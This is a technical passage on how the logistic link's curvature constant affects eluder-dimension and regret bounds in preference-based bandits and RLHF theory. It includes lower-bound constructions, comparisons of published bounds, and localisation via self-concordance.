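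The conditions on the slopes are necessary. The step function shows that, without a largest slope, P can have infinite dimension when ΔR does not. If the slope falls to zero, ΔR can have infinite dimension when P does not. Suppose the judge's choice is certain once the gap reaches 1, and every comparison uses the same opponent, whose reward is 0. If each of infinitely many other items is worth either 2 or 3, in any combination, then ΔR has infinite dimension. But the opponent always loses, so P contains a single function and has dimension 0. The comparisons then carry no information about the rewards, so a small dimension of P does not imply that the rewards are easy to learn.

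A milder form of the same effect explains the factor c in the scale of the second bound. At scale 0.02, a class with only the true rewards (0, 1, 5) and the wrong candidate (0, 1, 8) from the earlier example has dimension 1 in ΔR but dimension 0 in P. The missing surprise appears in P only at a finer scale. Comparing dim(P, ε) with dim(ΔR, ε) at the same ε can therefore make the probabilities look simpler than they are.

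A zero slope can also make the eluder dimension of P much larger than that of ΔR without making it infinite. The ReLU function, max(z, 0), is flat for all negative inputs. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses it as the link of a generalised linear model, which is then a neural network with one neuron, and reports that even this model has an exponentially large eluder dimension. The linear function inside the ReLU has a dimension proportional to the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor, so the exponential growth comes entirely from the flat half of the link.

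ReLU is more often part of the reward model than of the judge, in which case the second transfer bound applies. Li and colleagues study the functions max(θ·x + b, 0) on inputs x of length at most 1, where the combined length of θ and b is at most a constant M. They prove that the dimension at scale ε is at least (M/4ε)^(d/2).

Their proof, for M = 2, picks many vectors u of length 1 that all point in clearly different directions, so that the inner product of any two is at most 1 − ε. The candidate for the vector u is

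r_u(x) = max(u·x − (1 − ε), 0).

This function equals ε at u and 0 at every other chosen vector. If the true reward is 0 everywhere, each vector in turn is a surprise, because its function equals the true reward at all the earlier vectors. The number of vectors that fit grows exponentially with d and exceeds ten billion for d = 20 and ε = 0.05.

To extend this to comparisons, we compare each input x with x₀ = 0. Every candidate r_u gives x₀ a reward of 0, since −(1 − ε) is negative. The full class also contains functions with positive b, which are not zero at x₀, so we restrict it to b ≤ 0. Then r(x) − r(x₀) = r(x) for every remaining candidate, so the difference class contains a copy of R on the pairs (x, x₀), and its dimension is at least that of R.

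The rewards in the restricted class lie between 0 and 2, so B = 2 and r² is 5.7 for the logistic link. After adjusting the scale, the sharper transfer bound shows that the link can reduce the dimension by at most a factor of six. In this example, the link does not reduce the dimension. The probability that u beats x₀ is 0.5 under every candidate except r_u, where it is 0.5125. At scale 0.012, more than ten billion surprises are still possible with the probabilities.

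The dimension still grows with d at rewards larger than 0.05. With ε = 0.25, the formula gives 2^(d/2), or about 10¹⁵ for a hundred features. No smooth link with a moderate slope ratio reduces this to a useful size, so a guarantee based on the eluder dimension requires restricting the reward class.

The same holds for analyses that make assumptions only about probabilities. Chen and colleagues assume only that a preference function's probabilities of x beating y and of y beating x add up to 1. This allows cycles that no reward function could produce, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. But when the preferences come from rewards through a logistic link, assuming that P has a small dimension also limits the dimension of ΔR, to within the factor 1 + r² and the change of scale.

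## Is the exponential factor real or a product of the proof?

So far the factor r² comes only from upper bounds, which may be loose. To show that the link can lengthen the sequence exponentially, we need a specific class with a long sequence of surprises. Bakhtiari and colleagues construct such a sequence for logistic models from nearly perpendicular directions. The same directions give a long sequence for the probability class P, and varying the angles between them shows how much of r² is necessary.

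### A lower bound for logistic models

Bakhtiari and colleagues measure disagreement by excess loss instead of squared differences. Suppose an action truly succeeds with probability p and a candidate predicts q. The candidate's expected excess loss is the amount by which its average logistic loss exceeds that of the true function:

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If an action succeeds 1 percent of the time, a candidate that predicts 50 percent has an excess loss of 0.64, and one that predicts 2 percent has an excess loss of 0.003. For each candidate, the expected excess-loss class contains the function that maps each action to that candidate's excess loss. A new action counts as a surprise at scale ε if some candidate's excess losses on all earlier actions add up to at most ε, but its excess loss on the new action is above ε. The definition sums the losses without squaring them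 because they already behave like squared errors when the predicted probability is close to the true one.

Let the action features have length at most 1 and the parameters length at most S, so that θ·a lies between −S and S. Write b for the smaller of ⌊S⌋ and d − 1. For S ≥ 4, d ≥ 2 and any scale up to 1/8, the actions and parameters can be chosen so that the eluder dimension of the excess-loss class exceeds

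(d − 1)/(4b) · exp(b/4300).

This is the global dimension, which counts candidates no matter how far they are from the truth. For a localised version, the same paper proves an upper bound without the exponential factor. The constants come from the corrected version of the paper, because Marc Abeille found a serious error in an earlier one.

The constant in the formula is 4,300 only because the formula has to hold at S = 4, the smallest allowed value. With d − 1 = S, the formula's bound does not exceed 1 until S is about 6,000. The theorem behind the formula gives a stronger bound for large S, with an exponent that approaches S/40 provided d − 1 is at least S. With d − 1 = S, the theorem guarantees about 31 surprises at S = 200, which is fewer than the number of features, and about 15 billion at S = 1,000.

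The construction has three steps.

1. Choose unit vectors u₁, …, u_N in b dimensions so that the inner product of any two lies between −ζ and ζ. Only b vectors can be exactly perpendicular, but a standard packing lemma guarantees ⌊exp(bζ²/8)⌋ vectors once some overlap is allowed.
2. Add one coordinate in front. Action j gets the features (1, uⱼ)/√2. The true parameter is S·(−1, 0)/√2, and candidate j is S·(−1, uⱼ)/√2.
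3. Take inner products. The true parameter gives −S/2 for every action. Candidate j gives 0 for action j and −(S/2)(1 − uᵢ·uⱼ) for any other action i.

Under the true model, every action almost always fails. Under candidate j, action j succeeds with probability one half and every other action almost always fails. The candidate's excess loss on action j approaches ln 2, or about 0.69, as S grows, while its excess loss on any other action is at most about e^(−(1−ζ)S/2). If d − 1 is larger than b, the adversary can repeat the construction in separate blocks of coordinates, which gives the factor (d − 1)/b.

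Bakhtiari and colleagues use the result to criticise a family of regret bounds. Regret should be small when the best action has a tiny expected cost, and some bounds are meant to reflect this by multiplying that cost by the eluder dimension under a square root. Bakhtiari and colleagues argue that the dimension grows like e^S and cancels the benefit completely, but the theorem proves only part of this cancellation. In the construction, the cost is about e^(−S/2), and a dimension of e^(S/40) offsets only a twentieth of that exponent. A construction with more features and smaller overlaps would offset more of it, as a similar calculation for P shows.

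### The same construction for preference probabilities

A comparison needs a second item, so let x₀ be an item whose features are all zero, which makes its reward 0 under every parameter. Then xⱼ beats x₀ with probability σ(θ·φ(xⱼ)), where φ(xⱼ) is the feature vector of action j above, and all the inner products are the same as before. The result below comes from a direct calculation, not a published theorem. The calculation uses squared disagreements, as the definition of dim(P, ε) requires, with ζ = 0.8 and S = d − 1.

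- On the new pair (xⱼ, x₀), candidate j predicts 1/2 and the truth is σ(−S/2). They differ by more than 0.49 once S is at least 10.
- On an earlier pair (xᵢ, x₀), both reward gaps are at most −0.1S. Both probabilities are therefore below e^(−0.1S), and their squared difference is below e^(−0.2S).
- There are ⌊exp(0.08S)⌋ directions, so the squared disagreements on all earlier pairs sum to at most e^(−0.12S).

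The sum must stay below 0.49², or 0.24, which it does for S ≥ 12. It also does at S = 10, where there are only two directions and the single earlier term is at most 0.14. So dim(P, 0.49) is at least ⌊exp(0.08S)⌋. The last column of the table gives Li and colleagues' upper bound for linear classes, applied to ΔR at the matching scale of 1.96.

| S = d − 1 | Steps in the sequence for P | Upper bound on the dimension of ΔR |
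|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 340 |
| 50 | 54 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 2,980 | 5,300 |
| 200 | 8.9 million | 11,900 |

The sequence at S = 100 is long, but the link may not have lengthened it, because the reward differences alone might allow 5,300 surprises. From about S = 110 the link must account for some of the length, and at S = 200 it raises the dimension at least 750-fold.

The sequence is longer than the one for excess losses because squared disagreements shrink twice as fast on a log scale. If a candidate assigns a small probability q to something that almost never happens, its excess loss is about q but its squared error is only q². An adversary can therefore include many more pairs whose squared error is close to zero.

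The length of the sequence also doesn't depend on putting the inputs in a particular order. Li and colleagues also study the star number, a stricter measure in which each candidate must nearly agree with the truth on all the other inputs in the list, not only the earlier ones. For the threshold functions described earlier, the eluder dimension is n but the star number is 2. In the sequence considered here, each candidate differs visibly from the truth on only one pair, so the star number is as large as the sequence's length.

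These numbers are still far below r². With overlaps of up to 0.8, rewards range from −0.9S to 0. At S = 200, B is 180 and r² is about 10¹⁵⁵, while the proven increase is 750.

Smaller overlaps close much of this gap but require more features. Let the vectors uⱼ have D dimensions, where D no longer depends on S. The packing lemma gives exp(Dζ²/8) directions, and the squared disagreements on earlier pairs sum to at most exp(Dζ²/8 − (1 − ζ)S). With S = 20, ζ = 0.2 and D = 2,900, there are about two million directions and the sum is at most 0.22, which is small enough. Rewards lie between −12 and 0, so B is only 12. The bound for ΔR is about 108,000, so the link raises the dimension at least 18-fold at a much more ordinary reward range.

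For a fixed overlap ζ, the sequence can have about e^((1−ζ)S)/4 steps if D is about 8(1 − ζ)S/ζ². The gap range is (1 + ζ)S/2, so r² is about e^((1+ζ)S)/16. The two exponents approach each other as ζ shrinks, and for each fixed ζ the number of features grows only in proportion to S. So no general bound can be a polynomial in d and B times e^(cB) with c below 2, and r² grows at exactly the rate e^(2B). This partly answers the question Li and colleagues left open. The exponential rate in r² is necessary when there are enough features, although polynomial factors may still be removable.

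With few features, r² is far too large. Suppose all pairs have feature vectors of length at most 1, and cover the unit ball with small balls of radius ε/(4S). Within one small ball, the disagreement between two candidates changes by at most ε/4, because the logistic slope never exceeds 1/4. If a third input from the same ball were a surprise at scale ε, the candidates would disagree by more than 3ε/4 on each of the two earlier ones, and the squares would add up to more than ε². So each ball contributes at most two inputs, and

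dim(P, ε) ≤ 2(1 + 8S/ε)^d.

For fixed d, this is a polynomial in S. With two features, S = 100 and ε = 0.49, it is about five million, whereas r² is about 5 × 10⁸⁵. Exponential growth in the reward range therefore needs both a large range and many features. For ranges of 10 or less, the nearly perpendicular directions do not show that the link makes any difference, because at S = 10 the packing lemma's count gives no more steps than there are features, whatever overlap is chosen.

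### When does a long sequence make learning slow?

In the construction above, no learner needs to take any of those steps. All rewards are zero or negative, and x₀ has reward 0 under every candidate, so x₀ is always a best choice. A learner that knows the class can offer x₀ against itself in every round and incur no regret. dim(P, 0.49) can still be in the millions because it measures how long the win probabilities remain uncertain.

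The learner does have to search if candidate j gives item j a reward above 0, because the best item then beats x₀. If every comparison is against x₀, this is a logistic bandit, in which each action succeeds or fails. Dong, Ma and Van Roy (2019) studied this case in *On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits* and devised the geometry that Bakhtiari and colleagues adapted. Actions a and parameters θ have length at most 1, and an action succeeds with probability σ(βa·θ), where the slope β corresponds to S.

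They introduced the fragility dimension to describe how badly the best action for one parameter can fail for another. It is the size of the largest set of parameters in which each parameter's best action has a negative inner product with every other parameter in the set. Taking the best action for the wrong parameter in the set therefore succeeds less than half the time.

How large it can be depends on λ, the inner product that the best action is guaranteed to reach whichever parameter is true. If λ = 1, every parameter has an action pointing in exactly its own direction, and the fragility dimension is at most d + 1. For any λ strictly between 0 and 1 it can grow exponentially with d. To show this, Dong and colleagues take nearly perpendicular unit vectors zᵢ and set

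aᵢ = (cos u, sin u·zᵢ) and θᵢ = (−cos u, sin u·zᵢ).

At u = 60°, θᵢ has an inner product of 1/2 with its own action and a negative inner product with any other action as long as the z vectors overlap by less than 1/3. At u = 45°, the inner product of θᵢ with its own action is 0, and multiplying the parameters by S gives the candidates that Bakhtiari and colleagues use.

When β is large, one of the N actions in such a class nearly always succeeds, the rest nearly always fail, and a failure rules out little more than the action just tried. Dong and colleagues prove that every algorithm then has expected regret of at least t/4 after t rounds, for all t up to N/2 − 1, if the good action succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/N, the others succeed with probability at most 1/N, and all N are equally likely to be the good one. With a million actions, the learner loses on average at least a quarter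 of a success per round for about half a million rounds.

The impossibility result follows by letting d grow. For any fixed λ below 1, any function f, any polynomial p and any constant ε > 0, no algorithm can keep its regret below f(λ)·p(d)·T^(1−ε) on all logistic bandits. The proof again requires the range and the dimension to be large together, because N is exponential in d and the success probabilities must lie within 1/N of 0 or 1, so β has to grow at least in proportion to d.

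The same paper gives an upper bound on the regret of Thompson sampling in terms of the fragility dimension, but that part is unreliable. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, found that one step rests on an inequality supported only by a plot for β = 2. Another step applies a regret theorem to a quantity that the theorem does not cover. The impossibility result uses neither step.

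In a logistic bandit, the learner can choose only the actions the problem supplies. Dong and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which the fragility dimension equals the number of parameters, however many there are. If the learner can also choose actions that point in the direction of each parameter, the fragility dimension falls to at most 4. In the preference setting, the learner may be able to compare the items with each other instead of with x₀, which cancels the −S/2 they all share.

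*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* contains a starker example of the effect of extra actions. There are A ordinary actions, say 2²⁰ or about a million, and 20 additional "cheating" actions. Each cheating action has a mean reward of 0 or −1, depending on one binary digit of the best ordinary action's index. A learner that tries each cheating action a few times can read off the index and play the best action from then on, so its regret grows roughly with log A. An optimistic learner never tries the cheating actions, because their mean reward is known to be at most 0, and its regret can grow like √(AT). Thompson sampling also ignores them.

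If exactly one ordinary action has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, as in Russo and Van Roy's example, the eluder dimension is at least A − 1. Here the dimension describes the optimistic learner's difficulty fairly well, but it doesn't measure the difficulty for the learner that reads the code.

The eluder dimension also doesn't depend on whether the learner is looking for high or low values. It depends only on differences between functions, so multiplying every function by −1 leaves it unchanged. For example, each of the ReLU functions of Li and colleagues is positive near one direction u and zero elsewhere. If the values are rewards, the learner must find the right u among exponentially many. If they are losses, the input 0 has zero loss under every candidate, and the learner can choose it from the first round.

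These functions are convex, and the same contrast holds for convex costs in general. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) reports that when a learner minimises an unknown convex function from noisy values, the eluder dimension and the star number are both exponential in the number of dimensions, but the decision-estimation coefficient, which the paper introduces, is only polynomial. This coefficient measures the best trade-off between regret and information achievable by any choice of actions, so it also covers algorithms that are not optimistic. A small eluder dimension is sufficient for low regret, whereas a small coefficient is sufficient and, in a quantitative sense, also necessary.

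## Where do published bounds put the curvature constant?

The factor r² matters to a learner only through a regret bound, and it appears in different places in published bounds. Where it appears depends on which class's dimension the bound uses and on whether regret measures lost reward or lost win probability. A bound without κ may still grow exponentially with the reward range, because the dimension itself grows exponentially.

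### Inside the dimension of P

Chen and colleagues work with the probability class P throughout. In each episode, their agent runs two policies (rules for choosing actions) and learns only which of the two resulting trajectories a person prefers. The algorithm, PbOP (preference-based optimistic planning), is easiest to follow when the agent already knows how its environment works and each policy produces the same trajectory every time it runs. Choosing a policy then means choosing an item, and each round has four steps.

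1. Find the function f̂ in P with the smallest sum of squared errors on past labels, where a label is 1 if the first item won and 0 if it lost.
2. Keep every function in P whose squared differences from f̂ on the past pairs sum to at most β = 8·log(2TN/δ). Here N is the covering number of P and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Let the width b(x, y) be the largest disagreement between two remaining functions on the pair (x, y).
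3. Keep x as a candidate if f̂(x, y) + b(x, y) ≥ 1/2 for every other item y, so that no item clearly beats it.
4. Offer the two candidates whose comparison has the largest width.

The radius β contains no slope, because each label is a direct, noisy observation of a function in P.

The best item x* stays a candidate with high probability. If x is also a candidate, step 3 implies that f̂(x*, x) is at most 1/2 + b(x, x*), and the true probability can exceed f̂ by at most another b(x, x*). So x* beats x with probability at most 1/2 + 2b(x, x*). Step 4 offered the widest pair of candidates, so b(x, x*) is no larger than the width of the pair (xₜ, yₜ) that the learner actually chose. The two items together therefore cost at most 4b(xₜ, yₜ) in win probability, and the counting lemma limits the sum of these widths. The regret in probabilities is of order

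√(dim(P, 1/T) · log N · T),

up to logarithmic factors.

The full theorem also covers unknown environments, adding a similar term for learning how actions change the state, with a factor √H, where H is the episode length. That term contains no link slope, since the agent observes the states directly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is computationally inefficient. It has to search over policies that may depend on the whole history of an episode.

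This theorem contains no κ, but the paper's bound on dim(P) for generalised linear models contains r², which multiplies the regret bound by r, or 38 for B = 5. Two policies can lose at most 1 in win probability per episode, and at B = 10 the regret bound does not improve on that limit until T is at least 30 million times dim(ΔR)·β.

Comparing more trajectories per episode does not help much. Chen and colleagues also let the judge compare n trajectories with each other in every episode, which lowers the preference term by a factor of √n for a given total number of trajectories. Offsetting a factor of 38 would take about 1,400 trajectories and a million comparisons in each episode.

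The PbOP paper calls its algorithm near-optimal in the linear setting because a lower bound matches the algorithm's dependence on the number of features and on T. The lower bound comes from problems in which each trajectory either passes or fails. The proof turns two such results into a comparison by preferring the trajectory that passed, or choosing at random with equal probability if both results are the same. If x passes with probability g(x), it beats y with probability (1 + g(x) − g(y))/2. This is a linear link with r = 1, so the result does not show that the factor r is necessary for logistic preferences.

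### In front of the dimension of ΔR

The alternative is to use the dimension of reward differences, in which case the slope enters the bound when labels are translated into gaps. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues) does this for problems in which each round starts with a context, such as a user's request. The learner picks two of A actions and decides whether to ask for a comparison. When preferences come from rewards, the paper's function class is ΔR, with gaps between −1 and 1, and its regret adds up the reward shortfalls of both actions.

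They leave the fitting to an online regression oracle. This is any prediction method that proposes a function before each label arrives and whose total loss exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most some Υ. For a finite class and the logistic loss, Υ can be of the order of the logarithm of the number of functions. The loss has curvature of at least c, so a small excess loss implies small errors in the gaps. The squared gap errors over all queried rounds sum to at most

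β = 4κΥ + (16κ² + 24κ)·log(4 log(T)/δ).

The AURORA algorithm keeps the functions that lie within β of the oracle's past predictions and lists every action that is best under at least one of them. If the list has only one action, the algorithm plays it without making a query. Otherwise, it draws both actions at random from the list until the accumulated uncertainty reaches √(AT/β), then switches to a rule that gives lower probability to actions with worse estimated performance.

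Let m be the smallest advantage that the best action has over any other action in any context. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most the smaller of

√(A·T·β) and A²·β²·dim(ΔR, m)/m.

If we treat κ, A and Υ as constants, this is the min(√T, d/m) rate that Sekhari and colleagues report, where d is the eluder dimension.

The eluder dimension appears only in the second expression. If two actions remain on the list, some surviving function ranks another action a at least as high as the best action, even though the best action's true advantage over a is at least m. The width of that comparison is therefore at least m, and the counting lemma limits how often the learner can offer such a pair. A random draw selects the widest pair with probability at least 1/A², which explains the powers of A. The first expression does not include the eluder dimension because the second sampling rule relates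 each round's regret directly to the oracle's prediction error.

The curvature constant enters both expressions through β. The first expression grows like √κ if Υ is large compared with κ, and like κ otherwise. For gaps of at most 1, κ is only 5.1 and β is about 20Υ + 536·log(4 log(T)/δ). A problem with B = 5 must be rescaled to fit the assumption, and rescaling does not remove the exponential factor.

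Larger curvature also delays the benefit of a clear margin. The second expression becomes smaller than the first only after A³β³·dim(ΔR, m)²/m² rounds, and since β can be of order κ², this number may grow like κ⁶. Sekhari and colleagues prove lower bounds that match their upper bounds in T and m, but these lower bounds do not contain κ, so they do not show whether any of the dependence on κ is necessary.

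Reinforcement learning in an unknown environment needs a different algorithm. PbTS, from *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, is a form of Thompson sampling. In every round, it draws one environment and one reward function from the posterior and follows the best policy for that draw. It pairs the resulting trajectory with one from the previous round's policy. It requests a label only if two more reward functions drawn from the posterior differ by more than ε, on average, in the reward gap they give between the two trajectories.

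Its regret is Bayesian, meaning that it averages over a known prior distribution of problems. Apart from a term εT for unasked questions, the part due to preferences is

κ · dim₁(ΔR, 1/T) · √(T·log N),

up to logarithmic factors, where N is now a bracketing number, a close relative of the covering number. The dimension dim₁ differs from the usual one in adding up absolute disagreements on past inputs instead of taking the root of the summed squares. It is never larger. For the one-parameter class θx at scale 0.1, the longest sequence has six inputs instead of ten, because each new input must now exceed the plain sum of its predecessors.

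In exchange for that saving, dim₁ appears outside the square root. The data bound squared errors, and converting this into a bound on absolute errors over t rounds introduces a factor of √t. For linear rewards with d features, both dimensions and log N are of order d up to logarithms, so the PbTS bound is κ·d^1.5·√T, whereas the usual dimension would give κ·d·√T.

In this analysis, κ affects the number of labels more than the regret. One of the paper's two bounds on the number of queries is of order κ²·dim(ΔR, ε/2)·log N/ε². For B = 5, κ² is about 22,600. B is again the number of steps in an episode, so κ grows exponentially with episode length.

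Another theorem in the same paper, for environments and rewards that are linear in known features, has a leading term proportional to √(κ + S²), where S bounds the length of the parameter vector. For large κ, this term grows as √κ instead of κ. The improvement is plausible for the logistic link because maximum likelihood uses the logistic loss, which is more sensitive than squared error to mistakes about lopsided pairs. If the true gap is 5 and a candidate estimate is 4, the squared error in probability is 0.00013 but the expected excess loss is 0.0047, 37 times as much. For gaps of 0 and 1, the ratio is only about 2.

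But the √κ rate can't hold for every link that the theorem allows. Under the linear link σ(z) = 1/2 + z/κ, telling which of two items is better takes about κ²/δ² comparisons if their rewards differ by δ. Setting δ near κ/√T forces any algorithm to incur regret of order κ√T, which exceeds the stated bound when κ and T are large enough.

### Bellman errors

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) uses the Bellman eluder dimension to measure a class of action-value functions, which give the total reward an agent can expect after taking an action in a state. An action-value function should equal the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, and the Bellman error is the amount by which a function in the class violates this equation. The Bellman eluder dimension counts how many times this error, averaged over the states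 and actions a policy visits, can be large for a new policy after being small for the earlier ones.

The algorithm again samples from a posterior and compares each new policy with the previous one. Its Bayesian reward regret is at most of order

H · √(d·T·β), with β = 98κ²·log(2HN/δ),

where d is the Bellman eluder dimension. Taking κ² out of the root leaves one factor of κ in front.

Feng and Fu state that κ = 2 for the logistic link, but that is the value for a linear link on gaps between −1 and 1. For the logistic link, κ is at least 4, and it is 150 for episodes of five steps, so their bound also depends exponentially on the episode length.

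The bound has two further weaknesses. First, it uses the dimension of an enlarged class that also contains averages over posterior distributions. Feng and Fu show that linear classes stay linear under this enlargement, but they concede that a finite class may have regret proportional to T. Second, the proof relies on a result for labels that depend on a single input. It applies this result separately to each step's value function, but each label here depends on the total rewards of two whole trajectories. Comparing totals doesn't determine the rewards of individual steps, so it can't provide the step-by-step accuracy the proof needs, which makes this bound less secure than the others.

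### The bounds side by side

Linear rewards allow a simpler analysis that doesn't need a general measure such as the eluder dimension. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2023) studies comparisons between trajectories whose scores are linear in d known features. When the agent knows the environment, the theorem gives regret of order κd√T, although the abstract omits the factor κ.

In the table, κ is always the inverse of the slope floor, and N is whichever covering or bracketing number the paper uses. The table omits logarithmic factors and the terms for learning the environment.

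| Source | Class that is measured | Regret | Preference part of the bound | Where κ enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | P | Win probability | √(dim(P)·T·log N) | Inside dim(P); up to κ/4 after the root for linear rewards and a logistic link |
| Sekhari and colleagues | ΔR | Reward, both actions | min(√(ATβ), A²β²·dim(ΔR, m)/m) | Through β, of order κΥ + κ² |
| *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (PbTS) | ΔR, with absolute errors | Reward, both policies, averaged over a prior | κ·dim₁(ΔR)·√(T·log N) | As a factor in front |
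| Feng and Fu | Bellman errors of the enlarged value class | Reward, both policies, averaged over a prior | H·√(dT·κ²·log N) | As κ² under the root |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Linear scores | Reward, average of both policies | κd√T | As a factor in front |

Wang and colleagues also measure a reward class, the enlarged R̄, so the link does not affect their dimension either.

### Paying for the slope twice

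The first row of the table can't be compared with the others until both kinds of regret are in the same units. Consider a linear Bradley–Terry problem with B = 5, where c = 0.0066, κ = 150 and r = 38. Suppose the learner has fitted the labels by least squares, so that squared errors in probability sum to at most β. Let

M = 2·√(dim(ΔR)·β·T).

If β limited the squared gap errors directly, this would be the leading term of the counting lemma's bound for gap errors. The following calculation drops smaller constants and ignores the slight change of scale in the transfer bound.

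The direct approach uses ΔR. Each error in a gap is at most κ times the error in the probability, so the squared gap errors sum to at most κ²β. The counting lemma then bounds the total gap error by κM, or 150M. The same quantity also bounds an optimistic learner's reward regret.

The other route goes through P. The transfer bound allows dim(P) to be r² times dim(ΔR), so the total error in probability is at most rM, or 38M. Multiplying every probability error by κ to turn it into a gap error gives

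r·κ·M = (κ²/4)·M ≈ 5,700M.

This is 38 times the direct bound. Because regret bounds grow like √T, the second route needs about 1,400 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret.

The bound accounts for the link's slope twice, for two worst cases that can't occur on the same pair. The factor r² in dim(P) allows for a surprise on an even pair after many lopsided ones. The conversion factor κ then applies the slope for a lopsided pair to this even pair, where the link is steep and an error in probability corresponds to an error in the reward gap only about four times as large.

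The discrepancy disappears when regret is measured in probability. The direct route bounds the gap error by κM, and a gap error changes a probability by at most 1/4 of its size, so the bound becomes κM/4 = rM. The route through P gives the same bound, 38M, without conversion. For a general link with largest slope L, the direct route gives the factor Lκ = L/c, which is r by definition.

A learner that already has a bound on regret in probabilities can convert it more cheaply. Such regret compares each chosen item with the best one, so it measures how far σ(z) has risen above 1/2 at the item's shortfall z. The logistic curve is concave for positive z, so it lies above the straight line from its value at 0 to its value at 5. Therefore

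z ≤ 5/(σ(5) − 1/2) · (σ(z) − 1/2) ≈ 10.1 · (σ(z) − 1/2).

For larger B, the conversion factor is close to 2B instead of growing exponentially. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for features and parameters of length at most 1, where reward regret is at most 7.4 times the regret in probabilities.

For Chen and colleagues' algorithm, this reduces 5,700M to about 380M. This is still worse than 150M, but it assumes that the link raises the dimension by the full factor r² ≈ 1,400. Ignoring constants, the route through P is better if dim(P) is less than about 220 times dim(ΔR). The nearly perpendicular directions described earlier guaranteed only an 18-fold increase at B = 12, so the real ratio at B = 5 may well be below 220, though no one has established this.

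Cheap conversion fails when policies produce random trajectories. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher average reward, 3 against 1. But the first wins a comparison with probability

0.7·σ(1) + 0.3·σ(−9) ≈ 0.51.

If these are the only two policies, the first is optimal by Chen and colleagues' definition and has no regret, although it loses 2 units of reward per episode on average, and no conversion factor can correct this. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid the problem in their equivalence by defining the preference between two policies as the link applied to the difference in their average scores, but a judge who sees one trajectory from each policy does not compare the policies that way.

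### Which bounds are out of date?

For linear bandits, several algorithms published between 2021 and 2024 had regret of order κd√T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues improved this to d√T + κd³, so κ no longer multiplies the term that grows with T. That term matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

The improvement also applies to probability regret. Since σ(z) − 1/2 is at most z/4, dividing any bound on reward regret by four gives a bound on probability regret. In linear bandits, the new result therefore improves on the leading rate of r·d·√T for probability regret that follows from Chen and colleagues' theorem.

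Bounds for kernel models, which allow smooth nonlinear rewards, have improved too. Ben Yahmed and colleagues report that an algorithm by Pásztor and colleagues (2024) had a factor of κ² in its regret, and that Kayal and colleagues (2025) removed the dependence on κ with an algorithm that works in phases.

The other entries in the table cover problems that these bandit results do not. Chen and colleagues, Feng and Fu, and PbTS allow the environment's state to change in response to actions. Sekhari and colleagues limit the number of labels and let an adversary choose the contexts. For bandits with general reward classes, Ben Yahmed and colleagues also move κ out of the leading term, but by replacing the eluder dimension with a new one that weights errors by the local slope of the link.

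## Can the exponential cost be confined to the early rounds?

A sequence of surprises can be exponentially long only if candidates give the link different slopes on the same pair. In the construction from nearly perpendicular directions, the true gap on each new pair is −S/2, where the logistic curve is almost flat. The surprising candidate puts the same gap at 0, where the curve is steepest. Variation in slope from one pair to another lengthens the sequence much less. If all candidates gave a pair roughly the same slope, we could multiply the pair's features by the square root of that slope and treat the model as linear, with a dimension of order d·log(1/ε).

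Candidates close to the truth have similar slopes. Localisation means analysing regret separately for the rounds with such candidates, so that the worst slope affects only the remaining rounds.

### How fast can the slope change?

The second derivative of the logistic function is σ″ = σ′·(1 − 2σ). Since 1 − 2σ lies between −1 and 1, |σ″(z)| is at most σ′(z). The logarithm of the slope therefore changes by at most 1 when the gap changes by 1, which gives

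σ′(z₁) ≤ e^|z₁ − z₂| · σ′(z₂).

This property is called self-concordance. The slope is 0.000123 at a gap of 9 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Both values are tiny, but they differ by a factor of only 2.7.

For other links, the condition is |σ″| ≤ M·σ′ for some constant M. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) gives M = 1 for yes-or-no outcomes and Poisson counts, and M = 0 for Gaussian outcomes. The probit link satisfies σ″(z) = −z·σ′(z), so M = B on [−B, B], and candidates must be closer to the truth before their slopes agree.

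The idea comes from logistic bandits, for which earlier guarantees were of order κ√T. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) removed κ from the √T term and left it in a second-order term. Zhang and colleagues give the full rate as d√T + κd². The method weights each past input by the slope at that input, using a matrix of features, so it does not extend directly to reward classes without features.

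### A dimension with a ceiling

Bakhtiari and colleagues extend the idea to general classes by localising the dimension. As in their lower bound, they measure disagreement by expected excess loss. The global dimension at scale ε allows sequences of surprises at any scale ω ≥ ε, and the localised dimension also caps ω at a chosen ceiling.

For generalised linear models, Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that the localised dimension is at most

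C · d · log(1 + S²L/ε), provided that the ceiling is at most 1/(4κM²).

Here S bounds the length of the parameter vector, L is the largest slope and C is an absolute constant. The curvature constant κ affects the ceiling but not the bound. The proof has four steps.

1. Move each surprising candidate along a straight line towards the true parameter. Its excess loss on every input is convex along this line and zero at the truth. We can therefore stop where the excess loss on the new input is exactly ω, and the excess losses on earlier inputs can only have fallen.
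2. Convert losses into gap errors. The excess loss is half the squared gap error times the slope at some point between the true gap and the candidate's gap. Since the slope is at least 1/κ, every gap error is at most √(2κω), which is at most 0.71/M under the ceiling.
3. Apply self-concordance. The slope at the intermediate point is within a factor of e of the slope at the true gap. If we weight squared gap errors by the true slopes, they sum to at most 2eω on the earlier inputs, while the new input contributes at least 2ω/e. The ratio is e², or 7.4, where the general transfer bound had r².
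4. Repeat Russo and Van Roy's matrix argument with each feature vector multiplied by the square root of its true slope. Every surprise now multiplies the determinant by at least 1 + 1/(e(e + 1)), about 1.10, whatever the reward range. Their original argument guaranteed only 1.00035 for the logistic link with B = 5.

With ten features and S = 10, the proof's constants limit the dimension to about 1,900 at the ceiling, which is then about 0.00001.

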